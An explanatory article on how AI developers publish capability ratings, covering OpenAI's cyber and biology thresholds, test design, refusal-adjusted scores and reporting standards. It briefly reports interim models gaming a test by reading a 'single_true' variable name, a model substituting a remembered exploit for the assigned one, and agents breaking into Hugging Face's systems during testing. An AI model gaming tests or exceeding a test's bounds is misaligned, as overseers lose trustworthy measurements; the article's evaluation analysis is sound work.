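# How AI developers disclose capability ratings, and how news sites and incident trackers report them

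## What is a capability rating, and who issues it?

A capability rating is an AI developer's published statement of how a model compares with a level of dangerous ability that the developer defined in advance. These abilities could contribute to harm on a very large scale. The main ones are helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research itself. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rated the model "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level on its scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, rate their models on their own scales.

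Each scale belongs to a safety framework, the document in which a developer defines its capability thresholds and the safeguards each requires. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures such as refusals, monitoring and access limits, which restrict what users can obtain from the model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, lists frameworks from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its example of a threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers consider the risk from a model with that ability intolerable unless it has sufficient safeguards.

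The frameworks began as voluntary promises by companies, and Anthropic (2026) still calls its policy a "voluntary framework". California and the European Union have since introduced legal requirements. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit those requirements, while keeping its older framework as the foundation.

Developers usually publish the rating in a system card, which some call a model card. This is a long report on a model's tests, ratings and safeguards, and the rating takes up little of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers the model's training data, its behaviour with users under 18, its resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts that users write to get round its refusals) and its tendency to exceed its instructions.

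### Who decides

The developer writes the scale, runs most of the tests and issues the rating. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives a central role to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. The group approves the threat models behind the thresholds (accounts of how a particular harm could come about) and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the advisory group and the board committee "may" be involved in the company's determinations, so it is unclear whether every determination goes before both.

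Organisations outside the developer, called external evaluators, also test models. One example is the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI brought in Irregular, a security company, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. OpenAI summarised their findings in its own system card and decided what to conclude from them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends some separation between the staff who assess a model and the staff who build it, to make the assessment more objective. This helps keep wishful thinking out of the tests, but both groups still work for the company that wants to sell the model.

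A determination is a developer's firm decision that a model does or does not meet a threshold. A developer can also publish a weaker "cannot rule out" statement, which means that the evidence is too strong to exclude the threshold but the question is still open. OpenAI made both kinds of statement about Astra. On 7 August 2026, it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability. On 18 August, it described "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It published its determination on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

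A precautionary rating falls between the two. It is a decision to treat a model as if it met a threshold without definitive evidence that it does. The verb in the disclosure often indicates whether a rating is precautionary. OpenAI wrote that it was "treating" its earlier GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology, which is compatible with doubt about whether they met the threshold. It wrote that Astra "meets" the Critical threshold.

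### The current scales

OpenAI's scale has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories. The version of the framework in force in December 2026 appears to be the second, dated 15 April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the same categories and level names.

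| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or, when connected to equipment, completes the whole making of a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention |
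| Cybersecurity | Removes existing bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
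| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024 | Fully automates AI research: either a superhuman research agent, or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |

All six definitions depend on the idea of severe harm, by which OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Ordinary fraud and harassment do not qualify, however common they are. High ability significantly increases existing dangers of that size, while Critical ability creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not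 plan to release it. Until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards for a Critical model, its framework commits it to halting further development.

One model can have several ratings, one for each risk category. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's ratings of the two models in the GPT-6.2 system card. Both are Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only GPT-6.2 Astra is High in AI self-improvement. A headline that calls either one "a Critical model" omits that the rating is for cybersecurity.

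Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic labels a model CB-1 if it can help people produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 if it can help with novel kinds. It has separate thresholds for AI research. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets lower alert thresholds, so that a test result can prompt a closer look before a model reaches a critical capability level.

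### What "Critical" means in cybersecurity

On OpenAI's scale, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers in many important, well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model is also Critical if, given only a broad objective, it can invent a new way of attacking a well-protected target and carry out the whole attack.

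Security specialists call an attack on an unknown flaw a "zero-day exploit" because the software's makers have had zero days to fix it. A "hardened" system has added defences that make intrusion difficult. In a one-sentence summary for general readers, OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The summary paraphrases the zero-day condition but omits the one about novel attack strategies. It also sounds a little milder than the framework's phrase, "without human intervention".

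The difference between High and Critical depends largely on how independently a model can act and how well defended its target is. OpenAI kept the GPT-5.6 models below Critical because two of them, Sol and Terra, could find flaws and pieces of exploits but in testing could not carry out whole attacks against hardened targets on their own. Astra was able to carry out such attacks. In one trial OpenAI gave it a goal, source code and standard research tools, and let its experts supervise but not advise. After 29 hours the model had broken out of a web browser's protective "sandbox", though on a version that lacked some of the usual defences. It needed 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

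The definition still leaves much to judgement, because OpenAI doesn't specify how many counts as "many" or how to measure "hardened". In Irregular's tests, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, and its successes included unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Someone with only these results might reasonably have hesitated over the rating. The stronger evidence comes from trials that OpenAI ran and reported itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague and the Critical one "extremely high". Less than a year and a half after publishing the Critical threshold, OpenAI judged that a model had reached it.

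### Why ratings on different scales do not compare

OpenAI and Google DeepMind use the word "critical" differently, so their ratings are easy to confuse. "Critical" is the higher of OpenAI's two levels, whereas Google DeepMind calls all its thresholds "critical capability levels." A Gemini model that reached one of those thresholds would not necessarily be Critical in OpenAI's sense.

The definitions also use different baselines. OpenAI's High level in biology is based on how much a model helps a novice beyond the tools available in 2021. A developer that used today's search engines and chatbots as its baseline would find less added help from the same model and might rate it lower. For AI self-improvement, the baseline is the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers in 2024, so any other company would have to rewrite the definition to apply it to its own models.

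Developers also differ in how they test models and in what follows from a rating. The Frontier Model Forum notes that assessment methods vary with a developer's resources, the capabilities it expects and how it plans to release the model. Some frameworks prescribe a set of safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, while others call for a second assessment of the overall risk. So if two companies publish different ratings, the cause may be the models, the definitions, the tests or how cautious the decision-makers are, and readers can't tell which from the labels alone.

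### Ability, test scores and remaining risk

A rating is a judgement based on expert opinion and many benchmark scores, each from a fixed set of tasks, so it can differ from what any one score suggests. For example, ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent, but OpenAI warned that the figure might be inflated because Astra may have met some of the flaws in its training data. On one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw the testers had given it, but recalled a different one from memory and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. During that test, Astra found and exploited two previously unreported flaws.

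A high score does not always lead to a higher rating either. Astra scored 57.8 per cent on a test called VCT, the best result SecureBio has recorded so far. But OpenAI also uses a new test to look for Critical ability in biology, in which the model predicts how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI set an indicative threshold of 9.40 or lower for the error score, and Astra's was well above that, at 13.13. OpenAI concedes that such thresholds are difficult to set, and based this one on a statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

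Ratings are also much coarser than scores. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra are both rated Critical in cybersecurity, although thezvi thinks the tests show a moderate gain from the first to the second. He wonders whether OpenAI needs a level above Critical. Without one, the rating can no longer show progress in that category.

For the public, the most important distinction is between what a model can do and how much risk remains once safeguards are in place. A capability rating describes what the model can do, and evaluators often switch safeguards off to measure it. The cybersecurity results in OpenAI's post on Astra come from a configuration for approved defenders that ordinary customers do not get. In the same post, OpenAI separately claims that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm for release. It supports this claim with a test of refusals, in which Astra refused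 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Either claim could fail without the other. If somebody found a way round the refusals, the risk would rise but the capability rating would stay the same.

Models with the same rating can also be available to very different groups of users. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find security flaws and work out how attackers could use them, to only a few customers it had vetted. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that this model is also rated Critical. OpenAI relies on refusals and monitoring to limit what the broad public can obtain from Astra, but relies much more on restricting who has access to GPT-6 Cyber.

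The UK AI Security Institute drew the same distinction after testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6 Astra completed the attack in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, though a setup error had started both models further inside the network than the researchers intended. The institute pointed out that a real attacker would have to get into the network first, deal with the model's safeguards and monitoring, and evade any security team on watch. Mathur, the journalist who covered the test in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, doubted that these barriers would stop an attack. His doubt concerns the remaining risk, so readers can share or reject it without disputing the rating.

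### From test to summary

A rating usually goes through several steps before it reaches a general reader. The developer tests a model internally, makes its determination and publishes the system card, sometimes after announcing the result in a blog post. Journalists report the rating, often in a headline and a few lines. Wikis take it from the news, and so do aggregators, which are sites that collect, summarise or repackage other people's reports. It may also enter an incident monitor, a database of harms and near-harms involving AI that editors compile by hand or software compiles from news stories. Finally, a chatbot or search engine may condense any of these into a sentence. The time between two steps is the reporting lag. Because of this lag, a summary written today can rely on a "cannot rule out" statement that the developer has since replaced with a determination.

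## How do test results become a published rating?

A developer cannot safely test whether a model would help somebody release a pathogen or shut down a power grid. Instead, it identifies the steps in such an attack that would stop most people, tests the model on stand-ins for those steps, and judges whether the results together show the ability described in its threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic both roughly follow this process. Much of the judgement goes into choosing the stand-ins and interpreting the scores, and often the only sign of it that the public sees is the verb in the published rating.

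### Choosing what to test

OpenAI begins with a threat model. For the High level in biology, it imagines a novice who wants to make a known pathogen. It hypothesises that one of the main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, including knowledge that experienced scientists have but seldom write down. Its four High tests therefore cover laboratory problems and how to fix them. For the Critical level, OpenAI imagines an expert trying to make a new pathogen, whose obstacles include finding ideas and designing the organism. In the tests at that level, the model has to predict how proteins and viruses behave. In cybersecurity, the scenarios include disrupting critical infrastructure and breaking into financial systems to cause billions in losses.

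OpenAI keeps some of this reasoning private. It wrote three detailed biological scenarios for the High level, each with a different pathogen and attacker, and shared them only with selected outside experts because the details might help an attacker. It prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones and uses the biological results as indicators for both, so a High rating in "biology and chemistry" is based mostly on biology.

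The choice of scenario can affect a rating before anyone runs a test. For example, thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the newer wording of Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He thought this was a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering no others. Tests designed around it could miss a model that made such weapons easier to build in some other way.

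### Which version of the model developers test

Developers test several versions of a model. In OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, the company explains that it tested these two reasoning models throughout training and then ran a final set of automated tests on the versions it planned to launch. (OpenAI's website dates the card to March 2024. This must be a mistake, because the models were the first that OpenAI launched under the April 2025 version of its framework.)

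The version of a model that customers use refuses many dangerous questions, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer. Developers therefore often train a "helpful-only" version not to refuse. OpenAI used one for several of Astra's Critical tests in biology. For the High tests, it used the customer version and counted each refusal as a correct answer to get a deliberately generous upper limit on the model's ability.

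| High test in biology | OpenAI's indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

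Astra passed three of the four thresholds with this adjustment and only two without it. On the tacit knowledge test, counting refusals as correct lifted the score from well below the threshold to well above it. The method makes sense if the aim is to avoid underestimating a danger, but the 90 per cent does not mean that Astra answered nine questions in ten correctly. A model that refused every question would score 100 per cent. OpenAI attributes the large jumps on some of these tests mostly to safety training, since Astra refused more often than earlier models. SecureBio excludes refused questions from the calculation, and reached 57.8 per cent on what appears to be the same virology test.

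Safeguards include the model's refusals and separate software that monitors conversations and blocks answers. OpenAI's main cybersecurity results for Astra come from tests with Daybreak Blue, the setting for approved defenders. When OpenAI asked Astra to demonstrate that attackers could exploit particular flaws, the model completed 2.4 per cent of the tasks under standard safeguards and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue.

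A developer can also sell the same model under two names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable has additional safeguards in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, but any finding about what the underlying model can do applies to both.

A test score is a minimum estimate of what a model can do, even with every safeguard off. OpenAI warns that better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal abilities that neither its staff nor outside testers saw.

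### Tests that can rule a threshold out

Developers run quick automated tests first because a clear failure can be enough to rule out a higher rating. To test o3 and o4-mini in cybersecurity, OpenAI built two simulated networks and gave each model a goal to reach inside them. Neither model succeeded alone or with a rough plan, and they succeeded only after OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. In a separate set of security puzzles, o3 solved 59 per cent of the professional-level ones with 12 attempts at each. OpenAI concluded that neither model had reached a High rating.

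A developer can also skip harder tests because of a model's results on easier ones. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model that OpenAI released after Astra, scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every High test in biology, so OpenAI did not run the Critical tests on it.

A test of this kind works best when it is easier than the dangerous task it stands in for. In one of the Critical tests, OpenAI gave Astra laboratory measurements for about half of a set of variants of a well-studied human protein and asked it to predict the rest. Designing a new pathogen is far more open-ended, so OpenAI reasons that a model that does badly on this test probably has limited ability to design one. Astra scored 0.40, below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. It also missed the thresholds on the three other current tests, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat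 the model as Critical in biology.

Passing an easy test, however, does not settle whether a model can do harder tasks, and more models pass as they improve. Specialists call a test "saturated" when scores are too high to distinguish one model from another. Before assessing Astra, OpenAI had retired the two tests it had used for the High level in cybersecurity. It is considering retiring two of the three biology tests that Astra passed, so part of the evidence for Astra's biology rating comes from tests in which OpenAI has limited confidence.

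The thresholds also have weaknesses. Most of the High thresholds in biology come from the scores of small groups of experts: 36 virologists for one test, 19 scientists for another and 12 for a third. OpenAI has also described one threshold inconsistently. In the o3 card, 54 per cent on the test of published protocols is the experts' "consensus" score, but in the Astra card it is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. These are different statistics, and readers need to know which one OpenAI means to understand how good a model must be to pass.

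Models can also find shortcuts. In one protein test, OpenAI did not state how many of the five candidates in each question were correct. Some interim versions of Astra inferred that there was only one because a variable name contained "single_true". The final version scored zero on the test, which OpenAI has since retired.

### Expert trials

Once automated tests can no longer rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, developers run slower, more realistic trials. One kind is the uplift study, in which researchers compare what people achieve with and without a model's help. This kind of study comes closest to measuring what OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes. OpenAI acknowledges that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change" its conclusion about Astra.

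Anthropic ran a large expert exercise on Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes some of the results. Specialists used the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare earths. Of the 16 participants in the virus task, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September. Both results depend on people's estimates of something they had not tried, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison group would give.

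The same graders gave none of the plans more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also tended to overestimate the originality of small variations on existing work. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons. thezvi agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have changed its mind. He describes such close calls as a matter of "vibes", though he thinks most of them turn out well.

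His complaint seems fair. Time saved and feasibility are both reasonable measures, but here one rose sharply while the other stayed low. If a developer hasn't decided in advance how to weigh them, it can give more weight to whichever supports the rating it prefers.

### Review and determination

OpenAI sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that also approves the threat models. OpenAI reports that the group reviewed the results for o3 and o4-mini and determined that neither model reached High in any category.

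OpenAI describes the group's part in Astra's rating differently, writing "we determined" in the Astra card when it rates the model's abilities and mentioning the group only when it discusses safeguards. Staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the group's recommendation and then the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. So a model at High or Critical needs one decision about what it can do and another about whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI did not have to produce a Safeguards Report for o3 and o4-mini because they had not reached High.

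OpenAI does not appear to use a fixed formula to turn scores into a rating. In the scores it lists, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna each pass two of the four High thresholds in biology. Astra passes three, and OpenAI treats all three models as High. This may well be the right decision, since the tests differ in quality and counting passes would ignore that, but it means nobody outside the company can calculate the rating from the table.

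Anthropic's decisions about AI research show how open to dispute a judgement can be when a model is close to a threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic gave a low assessment partly because it had not seen AI produce a sustained doubling in the pace of its development work. It adds that external testing supported this assessment. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, among the organisations that tested the model before release.

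Two months later, METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. thezvi used this estimate to argue that Anthropic could not confidently place Mythos 5.2 below its threshold. The estimate does not settle the matter because it concerned a more advanced internal model, but its range includes a doubling, which is hard to reconcile with confidence that Mythos 5.2 is below the threshold.

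thezvi has drawn a broader lesson from cases like this. He takes such documents seriously but no longer "literally, in either direction", because he expects a developer whose model technically crosses a threshold in an apparently harmless way to change the threshold.

### What the wording commits a developer to

The last step is to put the decision into words. Of the five examples in the table, two are about OpenAI's earlier models, from the o3 card and OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), two are about Astra, and the last is from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5.5.

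| Model and date | The developer's words | What the developer claims | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | "do not reach" High (with o4-mini) | The evidence falls short in all three categories | OpenAI owes no Safeguards Report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | "decided to treat" as High in biology and chemistry | The model is near the threshold, without definitive evidence that it meets it | High safeguards apply |
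| Astra, 7 August 2026 | "cannot rule out" Critical in cybersecurity | The evidence is too strong to exclude the threshold | More tests, tighter internal controls and a determination later |
| Astra, 1 September 2026 | "meets" Critical in cybersecurity | The model has the ability | Stronger safeguards apply during development and before release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | "treat" as having CB-1 capabilities "but not CB-2" | It may help with known weapons but is not a substitute for the experts that novel ones require | Anthropic's expanded biological safeguards apply |

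OpenAI attached a warning to its "do not reach" rating in the o3 card. It wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help, and that it expected models to cross the High threshold soon. It also added safeguards that the rating did not require.

Four months later, OpenAI used the same phrase about GPT-5, which "remains on the cusp", but this time it treated the model as High. (The rating applied to gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons at length before it answers.) OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its main stated reason for the rating was to prepare for later updates, which might be more capable. GPT-5 may well have been more capable than o3, but OpenAI still described its models as about equally close to the threshold and had changed only its decision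 about how to treat a model that close. Someone who saw only the two ratings would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had found a dangerous new ability between April and August 2025.

Anthropic's sentence on Claude Opus 5.5 is harder to interpret because it uses the verb "treat" for both CB-1 and CB-2. For CB-1, the verb could mean either a finding or a precaution. For CB-2, it seems to mean a finding, since Anthropic gives reasons. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that earlier assessment. It says these weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human expertise.

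The risk of this argument by comparison is that if each model is only modestly better than the one before, a developer could approve a long series of small steps without noticing that the total is large. thezvi raises this concern about Mythos 5.2. He thinks its small improvement is unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but he doubts that the method would catch the model that does. Anthropic's best protection is the list of disqualifying weaknesses, because checking whether a model still has them doesn't depend on comparing it with the previous model.

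### Astra's rating, from August to September 2026

OpenAI tested Astra, an unreleased model, internally for several days and reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August. It announced the next day that, based on the results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. The post contained no scores, so outsiders could not check the conclusion.

In response to this conclusion, OpenAI immediately paused only the internal work involving Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, meaning a system that takes actions by itself. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) correctly reported on 10 August that OpenAI had yet to make a determination.

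OpenAI's own language then became less careful. In its post of 18 August, OpenAI referred to "preliminary evidence" but also wrote that it had "determined that Astra models may have a critical level of cyber capability". The word "may" left the question open, but a hurried reader could easily miss it and date the real determination several weeks too early.

The post also described another pause, separate from the one on 7 August. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then stopped some training of its newest models, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it secured its training systems. By 18 August, much of the work on Astra had yet to move to the more secure systems. The monitoring took roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the monitored models.

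OpenAI published its determination on 1 September. It wrote that it had gathered more evidence and run additional evaluations since the first assessment, but it did not date the individual tests. One of them, the second version of ExploitBench, probably came after 7 August. It was built from flaws that its title dates to June to August 2026, too recent to have been in Astra's training data. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol and produced far less text.

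The system card followed on 3 September, with more scores. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the problems in a test of working out what a program does without its source code, in the best of four attempts, against 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI asked the models to break software similar to some it uses in its own systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. Astra also did better in Irregular's outside tests, where Sol solved 34 of the challenges, well under half of Astra's total.

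All these comparisons measure Astra against Sol, an older model that OpenAI rated High. Astra scored well ahead of Sol, but that can't establish that Astra is Critical. Two models can be far apart and still fall within the same level, and OpenAI's account of the tests gives no pass mark for Critical.

The case for Critical therefore depends mainly on the trials in which Astra attacked a web browser and an operating system. OpenAI designed these trials to match the words "without human intervention" in its threshold. In most research of this kind, a human expert suggests ideas and steers the model away from dead ends. In these trials, experts could not advise Astra, though it could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents.

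It is unclear whether Astra fully met two parts of the threshold. One is independence, because staff intervened to ask Astra to adapt its browser attack to the official release. They gave it no technical help, so this seems a minor departure. The word "many" is a bigger problem, since OpenAI's own trials covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI says it based its conclusion on the whole investigation. It does not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra met, though its evidence fits the one about unknown flaws better than the one about novel strategies.

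OpenAI's wording became firmer over these three days. On 1 September it wrote "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold, and on 3 September it wrote in the card that it had "determined" that Astra reaches the level. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the card, uses only "meets". In the 1 September post, OpenAI also called Astra the first model it was designating at this level and accepted the stronger safeguards that go with it, so "believe" was probably not a hedge.

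### Are precautionary ratings a good idea?

The main argument for precautionary ratings is that proof can take too long. A developer may need months to organise a study of whether novices can do dangerous laboratory work with a model's help, and by then the model may have millions of users. If the study finds that they can, safeguards added only then will be too late. The main drawback of adding safeguards early, if they turn out to be unneeded, is that some people cannot get help with legitimate work. This drawback was small for Astra on OpenAI's own test, where the model handled 97.8 per cent of harmless biology requests without refusing unnecessarily, compared with 98.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

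OpenAI activated the High safeguards for GPT-5 while the evidence was still incomplete, and said so in the same paragraph as the rating.

The objection is that statements of a rating tend to leave out the doubt behind it. This can happen even within one document, as it does with Astra's biology rating. In its detailed discussion, OpenAI concludes that Astra should be "precautionarily treated as High". But at the start of the same chapter, it writes that it "determined" that Astra reaches Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, as if the evidence for both ratings were of the same kind. Later it calls its decisions to treat GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as High "capability determinations". A journalist could quote the opening sentence accurately and still report a finding that OpenAI does not claim in its detailed discussion.

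A precautionary rating can also become permanent. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025 without definitive evidence, mainly to be ready for later updates. Thirteen months later it again took the precaution of treating a model, Astra, as High in biology, and again left open whether laboratory studies would change the rating. Once the safeguards are in place, the developer has less reason to pay for the study that would show whether they are necessary. The two models have the same rating, although GPT-5 was "on the cusp" and Astra set SecureBio's record in virology.

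Astra's cybersecurity rating suggests an alternative. OpenAI tightened its controls on 7 August, 25 days before it made its determination, so it could act as if the model might be Critical without claiming that it was. The weakness is that OpenAI's framework ties its release rules to the High and Critical levels. A precautionary rating commits the developer to a known set of safeguards, but a "cannot rule out" statement gives it more freedom to choose its own, and a less cautious company might choose very few.

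For that reason, the precautionary rating seems the better choice when a model is close to release, as long as the developer repeats the word "precautionary" wherever it states the rating. OpenAI did this for GPT-5 in two sentences, but Astra's card doesn't use the word until after the summary.

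## How much of the evidence do developers publish?

To check a capability rating, a reader needs to know what the developer tested, how it ran the tests and which results would have led to a different rating. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a good deal about their tests but much less about how they get from the scores to the rating. Some of their competitors publish too little for readers to check much at all.

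### The STREAM standard

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a checklist of what a developer should report about a dangerous-capability test. They consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks, though the researchers think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Medical researchers already use a similar standard, CONSORT, to report clinical trials.

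| Part of the checklist | What the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The ability and threat model that the test concerns; which results would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions; how the developer wrote and checked the grading criteria; who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
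| Elicitation | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were active; the prompts, tools and other techniques that testers used to get the best performance |
| Model performance | Typical and best scores; the number of runs and the uncertainty; results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Which people took the test, how the developer recruited and motivated them, how they scored and how their test differed from the model's; or, without a human baseline, the reason and another comparison |
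| Interpretation | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have disproved it, and whether the developer wrote this down in advance; forecasts for the near future; the time available to study the results before release; any notable disagreement |

STREAM covers only the quality of a developer's report. A developer could satisfy every item and still rely on a poor test, but readers would then have the information to notice that the test was poor.

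The items on elicitation matter because small differences in the tools a model has can change its score. OpenAI first reported that Astra scored 61.6 per cent on World Class Bio, a test that SecureBio ran. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra had web search for that test and the comparison models did not. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI corrected the score to 59.2 per cent. The change is small, but nobody could have spotted the mismatch without knowing which tools each model had.

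Similarly, a claim that a model scores "above human average" means little unless the reader knows whether the humans were students or virologists. Developers also alter public tests. For its o3 system card, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but readers can't follow the changes unless the developer documents them well.

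The item most relevant to a rating is what would have disproved the conclusion. A developer that decides this only after seeing the scores can nearly always find a reason to prefer the convenient answer.

### STREAM applied to one biology test

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI also released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that only approved organisations can use. OpenAI rates it High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biology tests, including "Biorisk knowledge", which OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. This appears to be the 60-question test of tacit knowledge from the Astra card, because both cards give the same score for Astra and the same threshold of 80 per cent.

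| Result on the test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Rosalind-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Score | 63.3% | 78.3% |
| Score with refusals counted as correct | 90.0% | 85.0% |

The two models share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Infobae reports that OpenAI did no further training for GPT-Rosalind-6 and changed only what the model will answer and who can use it. Readers can therefore use one model to check how OpenAI treated refusals in the other.

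GPT-Rosalind-6, which has the same weights as Astra but refuses less often, answered 47 of the 60 questions correctly and would score 51 if every refusal counted as correct. Astra's ordinary score of 38 was therefore well below the number the model could answer, and its adjusted score of 54 was probably a little too high. The best estimate for the underlying model is between 47 and 51, a range that includes OpenAI's threshold, which works out at 48.

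GPT-Rosalind-6 therefore misses the threshold by one question without the adjustment and passes by three with it. With only 60 questions, a different but equally fair selection could easily move the score by five percentage points, or three questions. The test can show that the model is close to the threshold but can't reliably show which side it is on. This is why McCaslin and colleagues want developers to report uncertainty.

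OpenAI satisfies several items on the checklist. It gives the number of questions, the refusal rate, and the scores with and without the adjustment. It also explains that the score uses the model's most frequent answer over 32 attempts. This method filters out occasional errors, so a person who asks each question once might get somewhat worse answers.

On threat relevance, OpenAI satisfies the checklist only in part, because it keeps its detailed attack scenarios private.

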